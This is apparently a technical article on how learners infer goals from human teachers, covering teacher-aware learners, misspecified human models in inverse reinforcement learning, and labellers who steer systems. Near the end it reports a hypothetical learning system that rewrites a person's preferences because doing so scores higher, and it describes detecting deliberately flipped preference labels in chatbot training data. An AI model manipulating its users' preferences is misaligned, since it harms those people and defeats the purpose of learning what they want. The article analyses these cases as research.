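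Individual variation explains only part of the result. At 90%, the teacher-aware robot would still have outperformed the literal one, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in other, unidentified ways, and that literal inference is less affected by these departures. They suggest that designers might do more good by making robots easy to teach than by making robots that assume people are teaching them.

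This early evidence comes from one task with a small set of possible targets, and it does not show that literal learners are better with all human teachers. In the studies by Peltola and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues, learners with a model of planning did better than literal learners with human teachers. People in both studies knew they were helping a system learn and could respond to what it did. The people in *Showing versus Doing* prepared a route for a watcher who gave no sign of what they had understood.

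### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Replacing a poor teaching model with one that describes people better does not always help the learner. When Milli and Dragan gave the teacher-aware robot the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' routes far more accurately, the robot's guesses did not improve.

They explain how this can happen with a small proof. A model of a teacher assigns a probability to each action x given the target θ, and its *predictive likelihood* is the product of these probabilities over the data. Its *inferential likelihood* is the product of the probabilities that a learner would give to the true targets after applying Bayes' rule with that model. Consider two targets that the learner thinks equally likely, three possible actions, and nine observations:

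| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations with target A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations with target B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model 1, target A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, target B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, target A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, target B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine observations four times as probable as model 2 does. But actions 1 and 3 identify the target under either model, so only action 2 leaves anything to infer. After action 2, a learner with model 1 gives each target a probability of ½. A learner with model 2 gives A a probability of ⅓ and B a probability of ⅔. Action 2 came once from A and twice from B, so the inferential likelihoods are

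- model 1: (½)³ = 0.125
- model 2: ⅓ × (⅔)² = 0.148.

Model 2 makes worse predictions than model 1 but better inferences about the target. In this example, its error offsets an error in the learner's prior, which gives target B a probability of only ½ although B appears in six of the nine observations. With a prior of ⅔ for B, model 1 would also reach 0.148.

Even with a correct prior, a teacher model that predicts behaviour better can lead the learner to worse inferences. Suppose people often pause on a route whatever colours are safe. A model that leaves out the pauses predicts the routes badly, but this doesn't affect the learner's inferences about the safe colours, because pauses are equally common for every target. A model that gets the pauses right but is slightly wrong about which tiles teachers seek out would predict the routes better, yet the learner using it would infer the safe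 colours less accurately. A good fit to behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a teacher model is ready for use. A designer who has some data with known targets can test the learner's inferences directly.

### Mismatched teachers in simulations

In their 2019 word-search simulations, Peltola and colleagues also paired each learner with the wrong teacher. With a truthful teacher, a learner that expected planning did markedly worse than a literal learner. A literal learner did better with a planning teacher, despite the mismatch, than with a truthful one. The ranking of the four pairings matched the order in Milli and Dragan's theorem, although the theorem does not strictly cover these learners because they used Thompson sampling. A learner that allowed for both kinds of teacher avoided most of the loss.

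In 2021, Yuan and colleagues ran a control condition in which the teacher was a program that picked arrows on the map at random. The teacher-aware learner lost its advantage over the literal learner, and its results varied much more from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, since the learner looks for a reason behind each choice when there is none.

A small case from the section on inference shows how the variation arises. The learner starts at 0, the true value is 1, and the batch contains one example with x = 1 and one with x = 2. With β = 10, the two learners make these moves:

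| Example the teacher picks | Literal learner moves to | Teacher-aware learner moves to |
|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| x = 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Average if the teacher picks at random | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A helpful teacher would pick x = 2. When a random teacher picks x = 1, the teacher-aware learner infers that the target is one for which x = 2 would have been a bad lesson, and ends up further from the truth than it began. Over many random picks, the lucky and unlucky steps nearly cancel, so its average progress is almost the same as the literal learner's, but its estimates are spread about twice as widely.

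The damage was milder than in the word search because every arrow in this task showed a correct move, so even a randomly chosen arrow taught the learner something true. In the word search, the learner had only the teacher's yes or no, so a wrong model of the teacher changed how it interpreted all its evidence.

### How errors pass into the inferred reward

Wrong models of planning teachers are one case of a wider problem in inverse reinforcement learning. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a robot that knew which kind of irrationality a simulated person had with a robot that always assumed softmax choice. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality, so a biased person can be a good source of information if the learner knows the bias.

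One of their examples concerns the planning horizon. A person on a grid can go to a small reward nearby or a larger one further off, but looks at most four steps ahead and so sees only the small one. A learner that assumes softmax choice also assumes the person considered both, so it infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both discouraging and encouraging results on how accurate a model of a person has to be. It measures the model's error by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and large when it gives low probabilities to actions the person often takes. In the two-option example, the 0.95 that a teacher-aware learner loses with a truthful teacher is exactly this divergence between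 the teacher's real label probabilities and those in the learner's model.

When actions are continuous, as in setting the power of an engine, a small error in the model of the teacher can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any model, any set of demonstrations and any limit, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behavior diverges from the model by no more than that limit in every situation. The demonstrations are this person's most likely actions, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

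The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. It describes someone who strongly favours a power setting of, say, 0.7312 but not 0.7311. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. The construction also requires infinitely many actions, so it does not apply to a teacher who can only answer yes or no.

The encouraging answer requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Under this condition,

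average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) · divergence

The average is over possible datasets, and the divergence covers only situations that the person meets. Halving the divergence also halves the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues say that the condition roughly rules out a person who becomes averse to chocolate as its reward rises. They also give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails.

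The planned labels of Peltola and colleagues do not quite meet the condition. The logarithm of the one-step likelihood curves downwards, but it flattens as the teacher's choice becomes nearly certain. It is completely flat for the weight on the constant feature, because planned labels contain no information about that weight. A prior on the weights supplies some of the missing curvature, but the theorem is about learners without a prior.

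### Limits that grow with the bias

Hong and colleagues also work out how much divergence particular biases can cause. If a person discounts the future by γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 · n · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where n is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar formula covers a person who is wrong about how the world responds to actions. Both limits shrink in proportion to the bias, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. A divergence of that size would allow the model to give the person's usual action less than a thousandth of its true probability.

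Their experiments gave better results than these limits guarantee. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward of 1 or go on past lava to a larger reward of unknown size. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In a moon-landing game, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

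For a test with real behaviour, ten people played the landing game. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then gradually shifted the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to the imitation. As the model shifted, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

This early result is compatible with the failure of the mixture model in Milli and Dragan's study. Each step in the landing experiment brought the model closer to the exact behaviour that had produced the data, and the learner had one number to infer. A designer who improves a model of real teachers does not know their exact behaviour, so the new model may fix errors that do not affect the inference and leave those that do.

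### Exact conditions for a safe mistake

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the learner's model are harmless. They assume that the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward function that reproduces the observed behaviour under its model. Their weaker standard of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

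| Learner's model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the whole order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None (the order is unrecoverable even without an error) |
| Follows the softmax rule | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |

The softmax model is much safer than the assumption of perfect behaviour, but it is not safe when the person is teaching. The condition in the middle column requires the person's most frequent action in every situation to be the best one for the task. A teacher who walks back and forth over safe tiles deliberately violates this condition, as does a robot's human partner who makes one paperclip and one staple when staples are worth slightly more.

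Both standards are all-or-nothing. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that slightly wrong assumptions can lead to rewards that are more than slightly wrong, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had expected in their previous paper. The 2024 paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both functions rank all policies in the same order. It ignores the overall size of the rewards and any part of them that cannot affect the ranking.

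It has been proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the softmax model, can guarantee a small error when the teacher deviates slightly from it. This is because people with opposite but very weak preferences behave almost identically. Suppose option 1 has a reward of 0.501 and option 2 has a reward of 0.499. A truthful teacher says yes to option 1 in 50.1% of cases, and would do so in 49.9% if the rewards were swapped. If the real teacher says yes 0.3 percentage points less often than the model predicts, the learner infers the wrong order, and more labels make it more confident in that order.

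The mistake in this example reduces the reward by only 0.002 per choice, but the distance measure counts it as the largest error possible because the measure ignores the size of the rewards. The theorem is therefore a serious concern for a learner that must rank options correctly, and a smaller one for a learner that only has to avoid large losses.

A wrong discount factor can cause larger problems. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.90, the two cancel, so they do not affect the person's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is equivalent to 910 on entry, a net loss of 10. A learner that assumes 0.90 cannot tell from behaviour whether the true reward function includes such a pair. Since the reward and penalty can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in the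 discount factor can completely change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world.

Skalse and Abate criticise the earlier guarantee of Hong and colleagues because it measures the plain distance between reward parameters, which can be tiny for two rewards with opposite rankings and huge for two with the same ranking. They also object that it assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Most of the disagreement between the papers comes from this assumption, because Hong and colleagues exclude rewards with hidden terms that cancel out, while Skalse and Abate allow them.

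The disagreement matters for a learner that models a teacher's plan. In the teaching process of Peltola and colleagues, the learner is the teacher's world, so a person who misunderstands the learner's query rule has the kind of wrong beliefs that Skalse and Abate find dangerous. But the word-search learner considers only rewards that depend on a few features of the next item, which leaves far less room for reward terms that cancel out. Skalse and Abate say that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true reward satisfies the restriction. Nobody has yet proved how much the restriction helps in the teaching process.

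They also point to earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from, an error that can be catastrophic. The teacher-aware learner of Yuan and colleagues could make this error with people, because it compares the chosen arrow with all the others on the screen. If a person looked at only three of the ten arrows, the learner would wrongly treat the other seven as rejected.

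In both papers by Skalse and Abate, a wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the inferred rewards without changing their order. That conclusion depends on unlimited data. If a planning teacher in the two-option example has β = 20 and the learner assumes β = 100, the learner's average log score after one label is −1.26, which is worse than the −0.69 it would get by ignoring the label. With the correct β, it would get −0.62. With enough labels, the learner would still settle on the right hypothesis, since the teacher picks the better label more often than not, but in a session of 15 questions it may act on a wrong conclusion long before then.

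## Working out which kind of teacher one has

If a designer can't tell in advance whether a teacher will plan, the learner can allow for both possibilities and estimate from the labels how much the teacher plans. The designer then doesn't have to choose between a literal learner and a teacher-aware one.

### A learner that allows for both

Peltola and colleagues combine the two likelihoods into a *mixture*:

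p(y | h, θ, α) = (1 − α) · p_truthful(y | x, θ) + α · p_planning(y | h, θ)

The mixing weight α is the probability that a label comes from a plan. At α = 0 the learner is literal, and at α = 1 it is fully teacher-aware. The learner initially treats all values of α between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and updates its beliefs about α and the target together after each label. Because the formula applies to each label separately, it covers a teacher who always plans, one who never does, and one who plans some answers and gives the others truthfully.

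In the two-option example with β = 100, suppose α is fixed at 0.5. If option 1 is better, the learner expects a yes 60% of the time from a truthful teacher and 98% of the time from a planning one, or 79% on average. After a yes, the learner is therefore 79% confident in option 1. The table compares this learner's average log score with those of the other two learners.

| Learner | Truthful teacher | Planning teacher |
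|---|---|---|
| Literal | −0.67 | −0.52 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | −0.77 | −0.26 |
| Teacher-aware | −1.62 | −0.09 |

With a truthful teacher, the mixture learner scores 0.09 less than the literal learner and slightly less than a learner that ignores the label, which scores −0.69. But it avoids most of the teacher-aware learner's loss. With a planning teacher, it gets about three fifths of the teacher-aware learner's gain. Its average score is higher than both the literal and the teacher-aware learner's if the probability that the teacher plans is between 0.27 and 0.83.

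The mixture learner improves if it can also learn α. It learns nothing about α from the first label, because it does not yet know which option is better and both kinds of teacher are equally likely to say yes. It can learn about α from later labels because a planning teacher is more consistent. If the learner keeps asking about option 1 and that option is better, a planning teacher says yes 90% to 98% of the time over the first five questions, compared with 60% for a truthful one. Five yeses in a row raise the learner's average estimate of α from 0.50 to 0.67. If the five answers alternate, starting with yes, the estimate falls to 0.31.

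### Simulations and a test with ten people

Peltola and colleagues tested the mixture in their 2019 word-search simulations. With a truthful teacher, the mixture learner did about as well as a literal learner, and with a planning teacher, it did about as well as a learner that knew the teacher was planning. This was true of both the reward it collected and how well it ranked the words. Every simulated teacher was one of the two kinds in the mixture, so the result shows that the learner can adapt to either kind with little loss in performance, but not how well it would do with a third kind.

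The guessing game with ten people is a harder test because the teachers were not programmed. Each person taught the same twenty target words to a literal learner and a mixture learner, in random order and without knowing which was which. For a given person and word, both learners started with the same random question. They chose later questions with Bayes-UCB, a rule that favours words that could plausibly be very relevant and adds less random variation than Thompson sampling. A question about the target earned one point, and a question about any other word earned noticeably less, depending on how similar it was to the target. Because points depended on the words the learner asked about, untrue answers could not raise the score directly.

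The mixture learner's lead in reward was significant after 12 questions, which is encouraging early evidence. But the study did not include a learner that expected only planned labels, so we cannot tell how much allowing for truthful answers contributed. Peltola and colleagues also do not report the values of α that the learner inferred, which would have indicated how much people seemed to plan. Yuan and colleagues' learner also did better than a literal one with human teachers, although it assumed planning throughout.

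A similar mixture did not help Milli and Dragan's robot learn from human demonstrations. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Peltola and colleagues compared a mixture learner with a literal one, while Milli and Dragan gave a mixture model to a teacher-aware robot that was already doing no better than a literal robot.

The teachers' situations also differed. In the word game, people could correct a wrong inference with their next answer, but the people who gave demonstrations could not. The demonstrators also had many more ways to depart from the model, because a route has many steps, while each answer in the word game is only yes or no. These differences suggest that mixtures are more promising for live question-and-answer sessions than for recorded behaviour, but no study has compared the two settings directly.

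### Different goals, identical labels

The estimate of α in the two-option example depends on which rewards the learner has ruled out. The learner assumes that the better option has a reward of 0.6, so it treats five yeses in a row as a sign of planning. But a truthful teacher whose preferred option has a reward of 0.95 would say yes five times in a row 77% of the time, almost as often as a planning teacher whose preferred option has a reward of 0.6 (80%). If the learner had not ruled out 0.95, it could not tell from these labels whether the teacher was truthful with a strong preference or planning with a weak one.

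Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person using a reward function and a *planner*, which includes any biases and turns the reward function into behaviour. A learner sees only the behaviour, and any behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

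Suppose a teacher always says yes to option 1 and no to option 2. At least four descriptions fit:

| What the teacher wants | How the teacher chooses labels |
|---|---|
| The learner to pick option 1 | Gives the most helpful label |
| The learner to pick option 2 | Gives the least helpful label |
| Nothing in particular | Says yes to option 1 and no to option 2 out of habit |
| To say yes to option 1 and no to option 2 | Does whatever is most satisfying at that moment |

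More labels of the same kind cannot separate two descriptions of a teacher that predict the same answer to every question. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever a system then does for the person, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible.

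One might expect the simplest description to be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this does not help:

1. Any pair of reward and planner contains enough information to work out the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone.
2. The "habit" description is little more than the behaviour itself, so it is about as short as any description can be.
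3. A realistic description is probably longer. It has to say, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what a person will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. Reversing both the reward and the planner changes nothing in the behaviour and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot tell a person who pursues a goal from one who pursues the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it.

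The third step is an informal argument. The comparison of lengths depends on the programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann assume is reasonable. The fourth step is the most damaging because it does not depend on how complicated people are.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour) that they did not learn from observation alone. The mixture learner also makes such assumptions. It considers only truthful teachers and helpful planners, so it excludes the last three rows of the table from the start. Its estimate of α can show which of its two models fits better, but not whether the right model is among them.

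### Questions with known answers

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice has three kings and two tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. Her call is consistent with two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the two tens.

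Seeing how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards would help show what she wants. If she knew that his hand was weaker than hers, she would call if she wanted money and fold if she wanted Bob to win. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even this conclusion relies on assumptions about how people behave. They also suggest examining whether her decision procedure uses her cards or Bob's behaviour, but this requires knowing what the parts of the procedure represent, and nobody knows this well enough for a human brain.

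A learner can apply the same idea by asking some questions whose target it already knows. In the two-option example, a learner that doesn't know the target can't learn anything about the kind of teacher from one label. If it knows that option 1 is better, a single no is 22 times as likely from a truthful teacher as from a planning one with β = 100. A yes is weaker evidence, since it is only 1.6 times as likely from a planning teacher as from a truthful one. Six separate practice rounds that each begin with a yes would favour planning by about 19 to 1.

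The word game could use practice rounds of this kind, in which the experimenter tells both the player and the system the target. The system could then identify each untrue answer. But the player would have to believe that the system didn't know the target, because otherwise they would have no reason to steer it.

Min and colleagues check chatbot training data against a small set of comparisons between replies with reliable labels. For each comparison in the main dataset, they estimate how the trained model's error on this trusted set would change if that comparison counted slightly more. This estimate is called an *influence function*. A label that raises the error is suspect. To test the method, they switched 6.56% of the labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour longer replies. The trusted set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the better reply was short. Their method found the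 switched labels more accurately than the language model GPT-4o and several methods that look for unusual data.

The method detects harmful labels, whatever their cause. It may not flag a planned label that helps the learner, and it cannot show whether a harmful one came from carelessness or from a failed plan. It also depends on a trusted set that represents the right judgments, and the designer has to decide what belongs in it.

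### Tasks with known goals

A learner that knows enough of a person's goals could work out their whole way of planning instead of choosing between two models. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who moved around a grid. Some were overconfident about risks, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to nearby rewards.

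In Shah and colleagues' method, a neural network first receives tasks with known rewards and learns to predict what the person does in them. The learner then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in new tasks. This works only if the person plans in the same way in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

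They also tried an approach that needs no known rewards. It learns the planner and the rewards together, starting from the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Assuming only that the person always plans the same way would not be enough, because someone who always did the worst thing for the opposite goal would also be consistent. Near-optimality excludes that person. In the table of four descriptions, it rules out the second row but not the last, because the teacher there is perfectly good at getting what they want.

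Shah and colleagues found in 2019 that learning a person's biases could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But their neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In these tests, an exact model with slightly wrong assumptions about the person worked better, though better planning networks could change this result. The researchers recommended combining known human biases with flexible learning. In the moon-landing game that Hong and colleagues tested in 2022, inference improved as the learner's model came closer to a program trained to imitate the players.

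A learner can gain a lot by identifying a person's bias. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two goals they have, so a learner can't infer the goal from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can tell where that reward is.

### Changing how the teacher answers

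A designer can also address the mismatch by influencing teachers to answer the way the learner expects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with people who compared short paths of a vehicle through a grid. The vehicle lost one point per move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal.

The learner in such a task has to assume what people compare, and it can misread sensible labels if it assumes the wrong model. Under the *partial return* model, people compare the points collected on each path. Under the *regret* model, they compare how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions. Suppose the goal is six moves away. Path 1 goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects three coins, for a total of 0 points. Path 2 goes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for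 a total of −3. In the standard formula with β = 1, the partial return model predicts that people will prefer path 1 with a probability of 95%. But path 1 leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, so the best total it can still reach is 41, compared with 44 for path 2. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer path 1 with a probability of only 5%.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence the labels in three ways: showing each path's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. The control groups usually answered "Which path do you prefer?" To favour partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to favour regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The last two rows below come from a version of the game in which tunnels moved the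 vehicle at random. In that version, one group was asked a question meant to favour a third model, *change in expected return*, which also accounts for luck.

| Change | Intended model | People with and without the change | Did labels fit the model better? | Did the learner find better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
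| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 and 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
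| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 and 10 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 and 10 | Slightly, not significant | Mixed |

The numbers on the screen had a clear effect even though nobody told people to use them. But a designer can display them only if the reward function is already known, so this experiment shows what is possible rather than providing a practical method. Training is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not carry it over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that they were tired, since they reported more difficulty concentrating than people who had learned the simpler calculation. The control group's labels in the new game also already fitted the regret model fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

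Changing the question is very easy, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In the game with tunnels, the question meant to shift labels towards change in expected return significantly shifted them towards the regret model instead.

Most of the groups were also very small. The significance tests compared individual labels, and each person gave dozens of them, so the p-values are probably too low for groups of nine or ten people. The last column is based on a visual comparison of performance curves and does not always agree with the column before it. In the same game, training in partial return made the labels fit the model better but led to worse rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to rewards being difficult to identify from partial returns. A designer who trains labellers should therefore test the learned rewards as well as the fit of the labels.

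### Making the learner easier to predict

A learner can also bring teachers closer to its model of them, without any training, by acting more predictably. In the two-option example, the better label is worth only 0.04 more than the other because a learner that uses Thompson sampling follows a label just 60% of the time. If the learner instead always picked the option it thinks is probably better, a yes would always lead to option 1 and a no to option 2, and the gap would grow to 0.20. A teacher with β = 20 would then give the better label 98% of the time instead of 69%, without being any more careful.

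This advantage depends on the task. In the twenty-word example, neither answer would lead a learner with such a fixed rule to "cello" next, so the answer would reveal less about the target. A fixed rule can also leave good options unexplored. The designer has to weigh these drawbacks against the gain from labels that fit the model better.

### Whether the preferences stay the same

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Their experiments cannot show whether they succeeded, because participants judged the paths by the values the researchers had taught them for coins, moves and goals. This let the researchers check the learned rewards against the true ones, but it left no personal preferences for the training or the wording to alter.

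With real preferences, it is harder to tell a change in what labellers report from a change in what they prefer. A labeller asked to judge "immediate outcomes" may report only part of what matters to them, which is harmless if the learner interprets the labels that way. But the labeller may also take the question as a hint about what the company values, and start to judge replies by those values. Dandekar and colleagues found that a short video of a crash changed which driving style people preferred. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgments because they expected their answers to shape a learning system.

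Even an untouched interface has this problem, since every question has some wording and every screen draws attention to something. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore compare collecting labels to designing a survey. One check would be to ask the same people about the same things later in a different way, or to observe their choices when those choices have consequences for them. If training changes only how people answer, these later choices should match those of people who were not trained.

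The danger is greater if the learning system can choose the influence. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves a new goal. Suppose the system is 99% sure that the original goal is what counts, and can earn 10 points by serving it. If it changes the person, it earns only 8 points by the original goal but 500 by the new one, which is easier to satisfy. Even with a 1% chance that the new goal counts, changing the person has an expected value of 12.9 points, so the system would do it. Armstrong and Mindermann classify such an act as overriding the person's preferences if the resulting behaviour serves the original goal badly. Applying this test requires already knowing the original goal, which the labels were supposed to reveal.

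Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of labels, each with an interface designed for a different model of the teacher. For example, people may say they would rather win a lottery than lose it when asked about outcomes, but say that buying a ticket is a mistake when asked about decisions. Using both sets gives the learner more information than either set alone and makes it less dependent on one type of question.

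## Teachers whose aims differ from the learner's

The planning teachers described so far all want the learner to find the target, even when they give false labels. People who label data may want something else. A rater may want a chatbot to share their politics, and a driver may want a navigation app to send other cars elsewhere. The learner then has to interpret labels meant to lead it away from the target, and the teacher may change its labels once it notices how the learner interprets them.

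### A sender who wants a slightly higher answer

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a model in which an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then acts on it. The sender faces no penalty for a false message, and the receiver cannot check it. The sender corresponds to the teacher, the message to the label and the receiver to the learner.

Suppose the target θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The learner picks an answer a and loses (a − θ)². The teacher loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants an answer that is too high by the bias b. Both sides know that b is 0.1.

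If the learner believed every report, a teacher with a target of 0.5 would report 0.6. The learner can work this out, so it cannot trust exact reports, but it can still trust a rough message. Suppose the teacher says "low" when the target is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The learner's best answers are the midpoints, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A teacher with a target of exactly 0.3 wants the learner to answer 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both answers. With a lower target it prefers "low", and with a higher one it prefers "high". Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, so this is an equilibrium.

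For any bias, the split x has to satisfy

x + b = ½ · [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

At a bias of 0.25 the split reaches zero, so "low" disappears and the teacher can no longer convey anything. An equilibrium with N messages exists only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, so a bias of 0.1 allows two messages and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. The learner ignoring the teacher is also always an equilibrium, because a teacher who is ignored has no reason to be informative.

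The learner's average squared error is 0.083 without any message and 0.031 with the two messages. Honest reports would reduce it to zero and would also reduce the teacher's average loss from 0.041 to 0.010. But the teacher cannot convince the learner that it will be honest, because it would gain from exaggerating if the learner believed its reports.

### Why a model of the teacher is not enough

A teacher-aware learner might try to subtract the exaggeration. If the learner subtracts 0.1 from every report, a teacher who has a target of 0.5 but wants the learner to conclude 0.6 will report 0.7. If the learner subtracts 0.2, the teacher will report 0.8. The teacher adjusts to any correction in this way, so the correction is always 0.1 too small. On a scale that ends at 1, large corrections also make the reports less informative. If the learner subtracts 0.5, the teacher reports 1 for every target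 above 0.4.

When the teacher's aims differ from the learner's, each further level of reasoning adds exaggeration, although it could make a label more informative when their aims matched. Past a certain point, the added exaggeration destroys information. The learner must also know the teacher's bias beforehand, because it cannot infer the bias from labels alone.

Modelling a teacher with different aims can still work if the teacher does not respond to being modelled. In 2021, Yuan and colleagues repeated their machine-teacher experiments with a hostile teacher that picked the least helpful example from each batch. A literal learner barely improved, while a teacher-aware learner improved steadily. The only change to the teacher-aware learner was to make β negative, so that it assumed the teacher preferred examples with low teaching volume.

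The two-example batch from earlier sections shows why this works. The learner starts at 0, the true value is 1, and x = 2 is the more helpful example. The last column assumes β = −10.

| Example the teacher picks | Literal learner | Learner that expects hostility |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| x = 2 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

A hostile teacher who thinks the learner is literal picks x = 1. A learner that expects hostility infers that x = 2 would have been the better lesson and gets almost halfway to the target.

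But a hostile teacher who knew about this learner would pick x = 2 instead and hold it to 0.18. Yuan and colleagues did not test such a teacher. They also told the learner which kind of teacher it had, and every example was true, so the teacher could withhold help but not lie. The experiment is good evidence that a predictable opponent can be informative, but it does not show that a learner can cope with an opponent who adapts. Later work on strategic labellers addresses that situation.

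### Listeners who steer their recommendations

Recommendation services are a practical example of partly shared aims. Listeners and the service both want good recommendations, but listeners may not want the service to know everything they enjoy.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, recruited 750 people for an experiment with a music player and analysed data from 657. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. Everybody listened for five minutes as they would on a normal music service. Before another five-minute session, the researchers told some people that the player would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing. The player chose all the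 songs in these sessions at random.

People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered most. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They also used the player's other buttons more, which the instructions had not mentioned, so wanting to please the researchers probably does not explain the whole difference.

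This is strong early evidence that people's feedback depends on what they think the system will do with it, but weaker evidence that they give false feedback. A listener who presses "like" more often may just be reporting more of their true opinions. If people were adapting their signals to get better recommendations, we would also expect the information about the program to matter more to those who were going to receive recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

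Their survey provides more direct examples. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands, which is the same kind of helpful untruth as the yes to "theatre". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that similar ones would not fill their feed. One person reversed their like and dislike ratings to stop YouTube from learning their taste. A service that modelled all these participants as helpful teachers would misinterpret the last person's ratings.

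About 47% of Cen and colleagues' participants described steering the services they use, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% average had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

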